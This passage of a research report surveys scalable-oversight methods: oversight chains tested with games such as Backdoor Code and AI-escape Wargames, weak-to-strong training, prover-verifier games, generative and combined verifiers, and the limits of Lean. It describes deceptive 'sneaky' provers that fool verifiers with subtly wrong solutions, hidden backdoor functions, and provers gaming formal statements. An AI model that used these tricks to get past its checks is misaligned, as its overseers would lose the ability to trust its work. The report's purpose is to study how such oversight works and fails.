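Two steps are best here, though only slightly. The chain helps only because a Guard in this example is 200 points better at the game than a Houdini of the same general ability. If that advantage were 1,500 points and the gap in general ability were 2,000, a single step would succeed 5 per cent of the time and two steps 90 per cent. If Houdinis were at least as good at the game as Guards of the same general ability, a single step would be best, because each extra step adds a game that the Guard will probably lose.

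The researchers measured skill in four games between language models:

| Game | What the Guard must do | Effect of greater general ability | Best chain's success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | As villagers, find and vote out one hidden enemy | Both roles improve, Guards faster | 13.5% |
| Debate | As judge, pick the correct side | Guards improve, debaters stay the same | 51.7% |
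| Backdoor Code | Spot a hidden malicious function in a program | Both roles improve, Houdinis faster | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI system from escaping in a simulated story | Guards improve, Houdinis stay about the same | 9.4% |

The debate result is not very encouraging, because a judge who guesses will be right half the time. Success rates fall further as the gap grows. If an oversight process had even a 10 per cent chance of permanent failure each time developers used it, their chance of keeping control would drop below half after seven uses.

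However, these percentages aren't forecasts for real AI systems. Engels and colleagues measured only single steps and calculated the results for chains by assuming that the steps are independent. The Houdinis were prompted to deceive, and many of their hidden functions would have been obvious to a person. In Backdoor Code, more capable models were more likely to write a working backdoor but no better at hiding it. The study is more useful for comparing the games, since its results suggest looking for forms of oversight in which greater ability helps the Guard more than the Houdini. It also provides little evidence about amplification itself, because the overseers didn't work with copies of an assistant.

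### Weak supervisors and stronger students

A chain also needs a way for a weak supervisor to train a stronger model. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) describes a 2023 experiment in which Collin Burns and colleagues trained a strong model using only a weaker model's predictions and found that the student could outperform its teacher. A GPT-4-level student with a GPT-2-level teacher recovered a substantial fraction of the performance gap between them. For example, if the teacher scores 60 and the strong model would score 80 with correct training answers, a student that scores 70 has recovered half the gap.

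The result is surprising because training rewards the student for reproducing the teacher's answers, including the wrong ones. One explanation is that the strong model already has relevant knowledge from its earlier training, and the teacher's answers bring it out. *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) develops this explanation mathematically. *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) supports it by evaluating hundreds of versions of language models saved at different stages of that earlier training. The ability to outperform a weak teacher was missing at first and appeared fairly suddenly as training progressed.

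In the simplified mathematical setting of *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism*, the number of examples the teacher labels also determines whether the student surpasses the teacher. Some limit on what the student learns has to be tight enough to keep out the teacher's errors but loose enough to let the useful pattern through.

For oversight, it matters more whether the teacher's errors follow a pattern. Suppose a teacher labels film reviews as positive or negative and gets one in ten wrong at random. A capable student can learn the difference between praise and criticism and ignore the mistakes, because they fit no rule. But if the teacher labels all sarcastic praise as positive, the student can learn that as a rule. *On the Blessing of Pre-training* proves a version of this for its own mathematical model, in which the student improves at first and then stops at a limit set by the teacher's bias.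 People's mistakes about hard questions often follow patterns, so a student that learns to ignore its teacher's random errors may still copy the systematic ones.

Several projects try to get more out of weak supervision. *Trust Functions* (2026) estimates when the weak teacher is reliable and uses those estimates to improve the labels before training starts. *DC-W2S* (2026) selects the most useful examples from noisily labeled data to train a student model that verifies steps of reasoning in biology.

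*Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026) has the weak model write critiques, on the grounds that this is easier than labelling or judging answers to questions it can't solve. The strong model answers a question, the weak model criticises the answer, and the strong model uses the criticism to guide its further training. The strong model then produces new answers with new errors, which the weak model criticises in turn. The strong model improved over successive rounds on tests of reasoning and alignment. The method resembles amplification because the teaching signal comes from two models working together. However, it relies on the strong model to make good use of the criticism, which a model working against its supervisor would have no reason to do.

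## Training verifiers and making answers checkable

Developers can narrow the prover-verifier gap by training the verifier to catch more errors or by training the prover to write answers that a weak verifier can follow. The second approach resembles asking for a certificate, except that nobody specifies in advance what it should contain. The prover and verifier have to learn a usable form of explanation during training.

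### Prover-verifier games

*Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (Anil, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) sets up this kind of training as a game between two neural networks. The verifier earns a reward for answering a yes-or-no question correctly. The prover sends it a message and earns a reward whenever the verifier answers "yes", whether or not that is correct. Both networks gain from a correct "yes", but when the correct answer is "no", the prover gains only by deceiving the verifier, so the verifier does best by relying on what it can confirm itself.

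The outcome depends on the order in which the networks choose their strategies. If the prover chooses first, its best strategy is to send messages that reveal nothing about the answer. If both choose at once, they may settle on a sound and complete procedure, but they may also end up with a verifier that ignores every message. In the best arrangement, the verifier fixes its rule before it sees the question, and the prover then looks for any message that passes. Anil and colleagues prove that every stable outcome of this version is a complete and sound procedure, provided the verifier can learn one.

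In one experiment, each image was a small grid of red and blue squares containing a single plus sign. The verifier had to identify the colour of the plus but could look at only part of the image. The prover saw the whole image and always argued for the same colour. It learned to send the location of the plus when its claim was true. When the claim was false, it sent the location of the most convincing patch it could find, and the verifier looked there and rejected the claim.

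The researchers then froze the verifier and kept training the prover against it. The verifier still accepted the true claims and rejected the false ones. A second verifier, trained with a prover that always argued for the right answer, accepted every false claim under the same attack. High accuracy with a cooperative prover is therefore weak evidence that a verifier is sound. But this was an easy case, because the researchers knew beforehand that a short certificate existed.

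### Helpful and sneaky provers

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, applied the idea at OpenAI to language models that solve school mathematics problems. In the main experiment, the verifier's initial training had used about a thousandth of the computation of the prover's. The prover was a single model that played two roles, "helpful" and "sneaky", depending on its instructions. Each round of training went as follows:

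1. The verifier reads right and wrong solutions to the same problems and learns to give the right ones higher scores.
2. The prover writes new solutions in both roles.
3. In the helpful role, it earns a reward for right solutions that score highly. In the sneaky role, it earns a reward for wrong solutions that score highly.
4. The researchers add the new solutions to the verifier's training data and start the next round with fresh copies of both models.

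A trick that fools the verifier in one round therefore becomes a training example in the next. An early sneaky solution calculated 3 × 60 as 150 and then 150 − 110 as 33. A later one worked out how much paint was needed to cover 1,150 square feet at 400 square feet per gallon. Its only error was to give 1,150 ÷ 400 as 3.25 instead of 2.875, so it rounded up to four gallons when three are enough.

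The verifiers also became harder to trick. Kirchner and colleagues trained separate sneaky provers to attack them, and the attacks generally took more training to succeed as the rounds went on. After the first round, no attack succeeded within 8,000 training steps against verifiers a hundredth of the prover's size, measured by computation. Verifiers a thousandth of its size remained vulnerable for several rounds. The researchers tried only a few kinds of attack, so the failed attacks don't prove that a verifier is sound.

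When the verifier was only a ten-thousandth of the prover's size, training became unstable, and one solution to a problem about people's ages ended with a sum of money. Unexpectedly, a verifier as large as the prover also worked badly. It didn't become harder to fool over the rounds, and the solutions were hard to read. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that a prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a verifier similar to itself, though they can't rule out poorly chosen training settings. If they are right, a verifier as capable as the prover can be worse than a weaker one.

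### What time-limited judges could follow

For comparison, the researchers trained another prover solely to get the right final answer. Its solutions grew longer, worked through each problem in several ways and eventually became largely unintelligible, although the answers were still right.

The researchers then gave 75 contractors up to 45 seconds to judge each solution, and collected about 16,000 judgments. The contractors became slower and less accurate as the correctness-only training went on. According to OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), they made nearly twice as many errors on the highly optimised solutions as on less optimised ones. With the helpful prover, they became faster and more accurate over the rounds. By the end, its solutions were as easy to judge as those the model had written before reinforcement learning, and more of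 them were correct.

Training a prover to satisfy a small model also made its work easier for people to check, though it wasn't directly trained for that. The evidence about deliberate deception is much weaker. In a pilot study, ten people judged sneaky solutions, and their accuracy fell over the rounds. They saw the rounds in order over about a month, so practice or fatigue may have affected the results, and Kirchner and colleagues call the study potentially flawed. If the result is real, the training makes helpful solutions easier for people to follow and sneaky solutions more likely to fool them.

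The method also needs an answer key, because the rewards depend on whether each final answer is right. For questions that nobody can answer independently, developers would have to hope that a model trained on questions with known answers still writes clearly. Kirchner and colleagues used only one set of problems and didn't test this.

### The accuracy cost

The helpful prover solved fewer problems than a prover trained only for correctness. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss a "legibility tax". OpenAI reports that the helpful prover improved half as much as the one trained only for correctness. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, give their accuracies as about 60 and 80 per cent, respectively.

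The way Kirchner and colleagues calculated rewards helps explain this. They compared each solution's score with the average for its batch and gave any solution below the average a reward of −1. A correct solution that the verifier scored poorly therefore counted against the helpful prover, which discouraged it from using methods the verifier couldn't follow. A formula that put correctness first made training less effective. They think that with that formula the prover's two roles developed recognisable styles, and the verifier learned to tell the styles apart instead of looking for mistakes.

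A loss of 20 points can cancel the benefit of clearer solutions. Suppose a judge misjudges 10 per cent of clear solutions and 20 per cent of obscure ones, and each prover attempts 100 problems:

| | Clear prover, 60% right | Obscure prover, 80% right |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers the judge accepts | 54 | 64 |
| Wrong answers the judge accepts | 4 | 4 |
| Share of accepted answers that are wrong | 6.9% | 5.9% |

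The judge does better with the obscure prover because that prover makes fewer mistakes. Clarity matters more when a prover might be giving wrong answers on purpose. But few developers will give up a quarter of their right answers to guard against deception they don't expect, especially if their competitors aren't doing the same.

Kirchner and colleagues say their comparison may exaggerate how much accuracy a model loses when it is trained to write readable solutions. They could have stopped the correctness-only training earlier, when the solutions were less accurate but more readable, although they know of no principled way to choose when to stop. The helpful prover also had to find the answer and explain it in the same text, whereas a person usually does rough work on a hard problem first and writes out a clean solution afterwards.

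### Solving first and explaining afterwards

Kim and Lee trained one model, the solver, only to get right answers. A second model, the translator, rewrote each solution so that a small verifier could check it, while keeping the solver's final answer. A sneaky translator received the correct answer and had to argue convincingly for a different one.

On 1,024 test problems, the solver got 57.0 per cent right and the combined system 56.9 per cent, so the combined system lost almost no accuracy. The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8 per cent of the time. A version of the ordinary game with the same kind of model scored only 22.3 per cent.

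Kim and Lee ran no trials with people, so it is less clear whether the solutions became easier to check. They observed that the translated solutions were generally shorter and better organised in the later rounds, and that the sneaky translator needed more training to fool the verifier in the second round than in the first. Their models were small and old by 2026 standards, and the solver was a 7-billion-parameter model from 2023. The ordinary game's very low score may also make the comparison look better than it is. Kim and Lee acknowledge that they gave the prover in that game no room to reason before writing its solution, which could account for part of its loss.

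A translator that is almost perfectly faithful also passes on the solver's mistakes, and the solver was wrong on 43 per cent of the problems. In the theoretical version of the game, the translator gets a higher reward for making these wrong answers convincing. In training, Kim and Lee used a formula that penalised convincing explanations of wrong answers, but this again required an answer key. In either version, the user depends on the verifier to reject a well-written explanation of a wrong answer.

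A translated solution needn't describe how the solver found its answer. That is acceptable in mathematics, where a proof's validity doesn't depend on who wrote it or why, but it would be a problem for someone checking the solver's reasoning for signs of bad intentions. Kirchner and colleagues still see a possible safety benefit in separating the solver's private reasoning from the translated solution, because training that reasoning to look good might teach the model to hide its intentions.

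### Verifiers that reason before they judge

The school-mathematics verifiers that OpenAI trained in 2021 read a solution and returned a number. In *Generative Verifiers*, Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues (2024) trained verifiers to write out a check of the solution and then say whether it is correct by answering "Yes" or "No". The score is the probability the verifier assigns to "Yes". Because a written check can contain mistakes, the verifier writes 32 checks and averages their scores.

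In one example, Tim replaces a $60 cable package with Netflix, at $10 a month, and a bundle of Hulu and Disney Plus, which normally cost $10 each but are 20 per cent off when bought together. A model's solution priced the bundle at $8 instead of $16. An older type of verifier scored this solution 0.999. The new verifier calculated the bundle's price, found the error and scored the solution 0.0015.

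When the new verifier chose among a model's attempts at school problems, the share solved rose from 73 to 93.4 per cent. The verifier also helped with harder, secondary-school competition problems that weren't in its training data, but it was less decisive on them. In one published example, it gave a wrong solution a score of 0.438, so some of the 32 checks must have leaned towards "Yes".

These verifiers are stronger mainly because they do more computation on each answer, and because writing out the steps works better than guessing a score at once. Some of their skill comes from knowledge the researchers supplied during training. To produce good examples of written checks, Zhang and colleagues showed a model a reference solution alongside the one it had to criticise. Without the reference, the model would get half of its verdicts right by luck, and many of the checks behind them were poor.

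Written verdicts can extend this kind of checking to answers that a simple program can't mark. *Crossing the Reward Bridge* (2025) uses verifiers that compare free-form answers with a reference answer in subjects beyond mathematics, code and logic puzzles. This method still requires someone to know the correct answer.

### Combining weak verifiers

Developers can also combine several verifiers that are individually unreliable. Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues (2025), in *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers*, built a system called Weaver from 33 openly available models, some of which return a score and others a written verdict. A generator writes 100 answers to each question, and Weaver picks the one it rates most likely to be right.

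Averaging verifiers' scores gives a poor verifier as much influence as a good one. Developers could weight verifiers by accuracy, but they often lack enough answers already marked right or wrong to measure it. Weaver estimates each verifier's accuracy from how often it agrees with the others. It converts each verifier's output into a vote for or against an answer and drops verifiers that seem too unreliable. It then assumes the remaining verifiers err independently.

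A simplified case shows how agreement can reveal accuracy. Suppose half of all answers are right, and each of three verifiers A, B and C is better than chance and equally accurate on right and wrong answers. Let *c* be twice a verifier's accuracy minus one, so that guessing gives 0 and perfect judgment gives 1. If errors are independent, verifiers A and B agree with probability

(1 + *c*ₐ*c*ᵦ) / 2.

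Suppose A and B agree on 74 per cent of answers, A and C on 58 per cent, and B and C on 56 per cent. The products of their *c* values are 0.48, 0.16 and 0.12. Multiplying the first two and dividing by the third gives the square of A's *c*, 0.64, so A's *c* is 0.8 and its accuracy is 90 per cent. The same calculation, which needs no marked answers, gives 80 per cent for B and 60 per cent for C.

These accuracies determine the weights. A is right nine times for every time it is wrong, B four times and C one and a half times. If A accepts an answer that both B and C reject, a majority vote would reject the answer, but the odds that it is right are 9 to 6 (4 × 1.5), a probability of 60 per cent.

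Weaver allows for different error rates on right and wrong answers and finds the accuracies that best fit all the pairs of verifiers at once. It also uses marked answers to 1 per cent of the questions to estimate how often the generator is right. Saad-Falcon and colleagues tested it on four sets of questions, including GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions:

| Method | Average of four tests | GPQA Diamond |
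|---|---|---|
| Take the generator's first answer | 68.4% | 42.9% |
| Most common of 100 answers | 72.2% | 47.4% |
| Plain average of ten leading scoring models | 69.1% | 41.3% |
| Weaver | 87.7% | 72.1% |
| Perfect verifier | 91.9% | 81.0% |

The last row gives the share of questions for which at least one of the 100 answers was right. Saad-Falcon and colleagues call the difference between that share and a method's accuracy the "generation-verification gap". Here it is a prover-verifier gap, because the generator has produced a right answer and the verifier has failed to pick it. Choosing the most common answer left a gap of 19.7 points, which Weaver reduced to 4.2.

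Most of these questions are multiple choice, so a perfect verifier would also get credit for right answers that the generator guessed. The researchers also tried grouping questions by the proportion of the generator's answers that were right, which requires an answer key. Weaver had trouble with much harder competition problems because few of the generator's answers were right.

Weaver's advantage comes from more computation, from the different knowledge of its models and from the weighting. This advantage depends on the verifiers making different mistakes. When they share mistakes, a second vote adds little information, and the weights can be badly wrong. Suppose that B and C are copies of the same verifier, which is right 60 per cent of the time, while A is right 90 per cent of the time. B and C always agree, and each agrees with A 58 per cent of the time. The calculation above would put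 the accuracy of B and C at 100 per cent and that of A at only 58 per cent, so Weaver would give more weight to the two worse verifiers.

Real verifiers are rarely exact copies of one another, but Saad-Falcon and colleagues found that each additional verifier helped less than the one before, which they attribute to biases that the models share on hard questions. They also trained a much smaller model to imitate Weaver's scores. It kept about 98 per cent of Weaver's accuracy and used far less computation, but a model trained this way can also learn the mistakes that Weaver's verifiers share.

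### Training a verifier and a prover together

Mathematical proofs written in ordinary language have no final answer that a program can compare with an answer key. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) report that models trained on final answers often wrote invalid proofs and approved proofs with obvious flaws. Their team at DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, tried to build a good verifier and prover by using each to improve the other.

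The verifier's training began with 17,503 competition problems. An existing model wrote proofs, and mathematicians graded a sample of the proofs, giving 1 for a complete proof, 0.5 for a sound argument with small errors or gaps, and 0 for a fatal flaw. The verifier learned to write a criticism of each proof and then a grade. Its reward was 1 minus the difference between its grade and the mathematician's.

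Under this reward, a verifier could earn full marks for grading a bad proof correctly even if it invented the fault it cited. The researchers therefore had mathematicians grade the criticisms as well, and trained a second model, the meta-verifier, to judge whether the faults in a criticism were real and justified the grade. They multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's score. The average quality of the criticisms, as scored by the meta-verifier itself, then rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the grades stayed as accurate as before.

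The prover then trained against the verifier. At first, when it had to assess its own proof in the same response, it tended to claim success even where the separate verifier easily found faults. The researchers made the self-assessment part of the reward:

*R* = 0.76 × (proof's grade) + 0.24 × (accuracy of self-grade) × (quality of self-criticism).

A prover that writes a worthless proof earns a reward of 0.24 if it admits this in a perfect self-criticism, and nothing if it claims that the proof is complete. A proof with small errors earns 0.62 if the prover reports them accurately, and at most 0.50 if it claims that the proof is perfect. The prover's best strategy is to find and fix as many faults as possible before answering, and to admit any that remain.

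As the prover improved, its mistakes became harder to find and its proofs took people longer to label. The researchers replaced this labelling with more computation. The verifier criticised each new proof many times, and the meta-verifier checked each reported fault several times and took a majority vote. If enough of the criticisms that gave the lowest grade held up, the proof received that grade. If no criticism held up, it received a 1. The researchers sent unclear cases to a person or dropped them from the data set. The verifier then trained on these labels, so it could learn to find in one reading what had previously taken many. In the last two rounds, the automatic labels replaced human ones entirely, and the researchers report that the automatic labels agreed well with experts' judgments.

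Reading a proof repeatedly is effective when each reading has some chance of finding the fault. If that chance is 10 per cent, 64 independent readings have a 99.9 per cent chance of finding it at least once. But if the verifier never detects that kind of fault, 64 readings are no better than one. The faulty proof then receives a score of 1, and both models are trained as if it were correct. The risk is serious here because each new prover started as a copy of the verifier, and the final system used one model for both jobs.

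For the hardest problems, the system wrote 64 proofs and criticised each one 64 times, which makes 4,096 criticisms before any revision. It then revised the best proofs for up to 16 rounds, or until one passed all 64 checks. Mathematicians marked the results:

| Competition | Problems fully solved | Share of points |
|---|---|---|
| International Mathematical Olympiad 2025 | 5 of 6 | 83.3% |
| China Mathematical Olympiad 2024 | 4 of 6 | 73.8% |
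| Putnam 2024 (undergraduate) | 11 of 12 | 98.3% |

The Putnam score was 118 out of 120, and the best human score was 90. These marks are stronger evidence than the paper's other comparisons, some of which rely on DeepSeek's own verifier to grade the proofs. According to Shao and colleagues, the proofs for the fully solved problems had passed all 64 checks, and the prover usually identified the real faults in its unsuccessful proofs. But only 20 problems were fully solved. Even if one in ten proofs that pass all the checks were faulty, a sample of 20 would have a 12 per cent chance of containing no faulty proofs.

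People therefore still set the grading standard, supplied the first labels for proofs and criticisms, spot-checked the automatic labels and marked the final proofs. The verifier learned from the expert labels what counts as a gap in a proof. Nobody has measured whether the automatic labels remain accurate on research problems much harder than those the experts graded.

Later systems kept the combination of proving, checking and revising. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026) describes two from the same year. Aletheia, which runs on Google's Gemini Deep Think, uses separate agents to generate, verify and revise proofs, and has moved from competition problems to research mathematics. Nemotron-Cascade 2 showed that compact models can come close to the best open models at writing proofs. The paper also cites a 2025 result by Huang and Yang, in which publicly available models reached gold-medal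 level by checking and revising their own work. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the procedure itself, without special training of the verifier.

### What Lean leaves unchecked

With Lean, no one has to trust a model's judgment about whether a proof is valid. The prover writes the proof in a formal language, and a small program called the kernel checks that each step follows from fixed rules. For example, Lean defines a number *n* as even if there is a number *k* with *n* = *k* + *k*. To prove that the sum of two even numbers *k* + *k* and *m* + *m* is even, the prover supplies the number *k* + *m* and the steps that turn (*k* + *k*) + (*m* + *m*) into (*k* + *m*) + (*k* + *m*). The kernel can check those steps without an explanation of why the prover chose *k* + *m*.

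The programs that help write the proof don't have to be reliable, so a user has to trust only the kernel, the computer that runs it and the axioms. Lean can list every axiom that a proof uses. This list reveals whether the prover has assumed its conclusion or left any step blank with the placeholder "sorry", which Lean accepts with a warning.

Shao and colleagues note that Seed-Prover, a system that writes formal proofs, solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, the same number as DeepSeekMath-V2. Readers rely on the mathematicians who marked DeepSeekMath-V2's proofs, whereas trust in a formal proof rests on Lean's kernel and on the translation of the problem into Lean. However, someone has to formalise everything a formal proof uses, and Saad-Falcon and colleagues point out that Lean can't process every mathematical proof. *LeanPRM* (2026) aims to combine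 the two approaches by using Lean to supervise a model that checks the steps of proofs in ordinary language.

Lean doesn't check whether a formal statement matches what its author meant. Suppose a company wants a program that sorts a list, and writes the requirement "the output is in increasing order". A program that always returns an empty list meets this requirement, and Lean will accept a proof that it does. The company also needed to require that the output contain the same items as the input. Even then, the proof would not show how long the program takes or whether it sends the list to someone else.

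Mathematical statements can be wrong in less obvious ways. For whole numbers from zero upwards, Lean defines 3 − 5 as 0 because there are no negative numbers. A theorem that begins "if *a* − *b* is less than zero" therefore has a condition that can never be true, so a prover can prove any conclusion from it. The kernel correctly accepts the proof, even though the theorem is worthless.

A prover that writes both the statement and the proof can easily cheat by choosing a statement that is easier to prove than the one people wanted. Training that rewards every proof Lean accepts will reward this too. A person therefore has to read the statement and every definition it depends on. For a theorem such as the 1979 conjecture in Anthropic's paper, this may be far less work than reading the proof. For a large program, the full list of requirements may be so long that people overlook mistakes in it.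 For a request such as "do nothing harmful", nobody knows how to write the formal statement.

Some mistakes are easy to catch by testing the statement on known cases, for example by asking whether an empty list would satisfy the requirement for sorting. Two people can also write the requirements separately and have Lean check a proof that the two versions are equivalent, but this won't catch a requirement that both of them forgot.

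## What measurements of language models show

Few answers come with a formal proof, so developers mostly rely on verifiers that sometimes make mistakes. Suppose a prover answers 30 per cent of questions correctly, and a verifier accepts 90 per cent of its right answers and 20 per cent of its wrong ones. Out of 1,000 answers, the verifier accepts 270 of the 300 right ones and 140 of the 700 wrong ones. So about 66 per cent of the accepted answers are right, more than twice the prover's rate.

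Now suppose the prover is still right 30 per cent of the time, but its errors have become more convincing, and the same verifier accepts 60 per cent of them. It accepts 420 wrong answers along with the same 270 right ones, so only 39 per cent of the accepted answers are right.

In general, acceptance multiplies the odds that an answer is right by the ratio of the two acceptance rates. In the first case the ratio is 90/20, or 4.5, and the odds rise from 3:7 to 13.5:7. In the second it is 90/60, or 1.5, and they rise only to 4.5:7. A verifier's accuracy, the share of its verdicts that are correct, doesn't reveal this ratio:

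| Prover's accuracy | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Verifier's accuracy | Accepted answers that are right | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 90% | 20% | 83% | 66% | 36 points |
| 30% | 90% | 60% | 55% | 39% | 9 points |
| 90% | 90% | 20% | 89% | 98% | 8 points |
| 90% | 100% | 100% | 90% | 90% | None |

The verifier in the last row, which approves everything, has the highest accuracy of the four and is the only useless one.

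*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) calls the improvement in the last column "verifier gain". It estimates how much better the results would be if the prover kept trying until the verifier accepted an answer. The estimate assumes that the prover has some chance of solving every question. If the prover always solved half the questions and never solved the others, a perfect verifier would have a calculated gain of 50 points, but more attempts would not solve the other half. To test the estimate, the researchers had 12 models check one another's answers, with up to ten attempts per question. The calculated gain predicted well which pairs of models improved most, and did so better with ten attempts than with three.

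### Finding flaws, describing them and fixing them

A model that recognises a bad answer can help a person more if it can also explain what is wrong. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) compared three abilities: producing an answer, telling whether an answer has a flaw, and describing the flaw. They trained each model on all three tasks together, so that it would have the same knowledge when critiquing answers as when writing them.

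The main task was to summarise one aspect of a text. In one example, a narrator recalls adventures with a quiet king called "Minecraft Steve". The summary set the story in a medieval kingdom, and the critique was that it should have mentioned the video game setting. People who could read a model's critiques found about 50 per cent more flaws than people working without them. When someone had written a deliberately misleading summary, people with critiques also found the intended flaw 50 per cent more often.

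Saunders and colleagues found that larger models were generally better at criticising their own summaries, even though those summaries were harder to criticise. But they found no clear trend of larger models closing the gap between their ability to detect flaws and their ability to describe them. They inferred that larger models still had relevant knowledge that the models didn't put into words.

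These results partly support Christiano's case for AI assistance, since people recognised more flaws once a model had described them, as he expects. But they also weaken his case, because a reviewer can't take a lack of criticism as evidence that an answer is sound if the model may detect flaws it doesn't describe. The reviewer could still ask the model for a yes-or-no verdict and send back work marked as flawed, even if the model can't explain why.

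Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, asked whether models could go further and fix their own mistakes. They had a model answer a question, review its answer, and then answer again using the review. They repeated the last two steps once. In a separate version, they used an answer key to stop the process as soon as the model was right. These are the percentages of correct answers on school mathematics problems (GSM8K) and multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge (CommonSenseQA):

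| Model and test | First answer | After one review | After two reviews | With the answer key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9 | 75.1 | 74.7 | 84.3 |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8 | 38.1 | 41.8 | 89.7 |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5 | 91.5 | 89.0 | 97.5 |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0 | 79.5 | 80.0 | 85.5 |

The answer key accounts for the difference. Without it, GPT-3.5 kept its answer to about three-quarters of the school problems, and when it changed one, it was more likely to replace a right answer with a wrong one than the reverse. The key made it impossible for the model to lose a right answer this way. On multiple-choice questions, a model told that its first choice was wrong can improve even by guessing again. Huang and colleagues found that some earlier reports of successful self-correction had relied on such a key.

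"Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet" compared self-correction with a simpler method, voting, using nine GPT-3.5 responses for each. Three copies of the model that criticised one another's solutions reached 83.0 per cent on GSM8K, while taking the most common of nine separate answers reached 88.2 per cent. Both methods did better than a single answer.

GPT-3.5's drop on CommonSenseQA is partly due to the wording of the review request, which may have pushed the model to choose a different option. GPT-4 was less likely to change its answers. The researchers tested it on only 200 questions from each of these two sets, so a fall from 82 to 80 per cent amounts to four questions. The results are better evidence that reviews didn't help these models than that reviews usually make answers worse.

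*The Generative AI Paradox* (2023) proposed a more general explanation, which is that models, unlike people, may be able to generate impressive work without a matching ability to understand it. Experiments with language and images supported this, though the results varied with the task. If a model can write a good proof without understanding it, its approval adds little evidence that the proof is right. Self-improvement needs the opposite pattern, in which a model recognises good answers more reliably than it produces them.

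### Measuring the GV-gap

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, gave the GV-gap a definition that covers both self-verification and checking by another model. Let *J*(*f*) be the average score of answers from a generator *f*. A verifier *g* scores each answer, and a rule *w* turns the score into a weight, for example 1 for an answer to keep and 0 for an answer to drop. Write *f*[*w*(*g*)] for the generator's answers after this reweighting. Then

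gap(*f*, *g*) = *J*(*f*[*w*(*g*)]) − *J*(*f*).

In one example, a model is asked five times how much someone earns for 50 minutes of babysitting at $12 an hour. It gives the correct answer, $10, three times, and answers $6 and $8 once each, so 60 per cent of its answers are right. The verifier keeps two of the $10 answers and the $8 one, which raises the share of right answers to 66.7 per cent. The gap is the difference between the two percentages, 6.7 points.

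A model that is already right 99 per cent of the time can't have a gap of more than one percentage point. The researchers therefore also calculated a relative gap, which divides the improvement on each question by the largest improvement possible. In the babysitting example, the relative gap is 6.7 out of 40 points, or about 17 per cent.

The models tested came from several families and had been through pre-training, the initial training on large amounts of text, but no later training. Each model wrote 128 answers to each question and checked each answer once. With most methods of checking, the smallest models didn't improve by filtering their own answers.

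On school and competition mathematics, the relative gap grew with the amount of computation used in pre-training, provided the model gave reasons before scoring an answer. Song and colleagues conjecture that the relative gap grows in proportion to the logarithm of that computation, so each tenfold increase adds about the same amount. The ordinary gap did not show this trend. More capable models fixed a larger share of their remaining errors, but they also had fewer errors left to fix.

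Models of different sizes also checked one another's answers. The table gives the gaps, in percentage points, for four Qwen-2 models on GSM8K. In this test, the verifier scored each answer by its probability of labeling that answer correct, without giving reasons.

| Prover's size (parameters) | 0.5 billion verifier | 1.5 billion verifier | 7 billion verifier | 72 billion verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
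| 0.5 billion | 3.4 | 8.4 | 13.4 | 24.9 |
| 1.5 billion | 5.2 | 5.3 | 11.8 | 21.6 |
| 7 billion | 4.9 | 5.3 | 4.7 | 11.5 |
| 72 billion | −4.1 | −1.5 | 1.0 | 2.4 |

Larger verifiers generally helped more, and stronger provers were generally harder to improve. The smallest verifier made the largest prover worse, because filtering by the verifier's scores removed right answers more often than wrong ones. This partly supports the claim that a verifier must be at least as capable as its prover. But the 7-billion-parameter prover improved slightly more with either of the two smaller verifiers than when it verified its own answers, so a weaker verifier can help if the difference in capability isn't too great.

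A developer can also use filtering to train a model on the answers it approved, then have it produce and filter new ones, and repeat. The GV-gap shrank almost to zero within two or three rounds, about equally fast in small and large models. The models' first attempts became more accurate, but their answers became less varied, and the chance that at least one of many attempts was right fell. Song and colleagues suggest that the models had settled on wrong answers to some questions because they failed to recognise right answers that rarely came up. A model can't improve indefinitely this way without new information.

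### How a prover's strength hides its errors

The filter calculation gives a much worse result when a verifier accepts more of a prover's errors. *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) measured how often verifiers accept errors. Fifteen models each wrote 64 solutions to each of 4,444 problems in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning about texts. Every model then checked a sample of every model's solutions.

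Stronger models tend to fail only on harder problems, which could make their errors look harder to detect than they are. To avoid this, the researchers compared errors only on problems that every prover had got wrong at least once. Nearly all the verifiers still rejected a smaller share of the stronger provers' errors. In mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68 per cent of wrong solutions from Llama-3.1-8B but only 17 per cent of those from the stronger Qwen3-32B.

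This verifier accepted 32 per cent of the weaker prover's wrong answers and 83 per cent of the stronger prover's. Even if it had accepted every right answer from both, acceptance would have multiplied the odds that an answer was right by 3.1 for the weaker prover and by only 1.2 for the stronger one. Qwen2.5-72B and Qwen3-32B come from the same developer, so a similar style or shared errors may account for part of the difference, but verifiers from other developers showed the same general pattern.

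The case studies suggest that a weak prover's errors are easier to catch because it often contradicts itself. A strong prover may overlook a case at the start and then reason consistently from that mistake, so its solution looks well organised but reaches the wrong answer.

Verifiers accepted right answers to easy problems more often than right answers to hard ones, but their ability to reject wrong answers didn't change in any regular way with difficulty. In some cases, the verifier solved the problem itself and compared its answer with the prover's. Its own answer was more likely to be wrong on a hard problem, and it then rejected the prover's right answer because the two differed.

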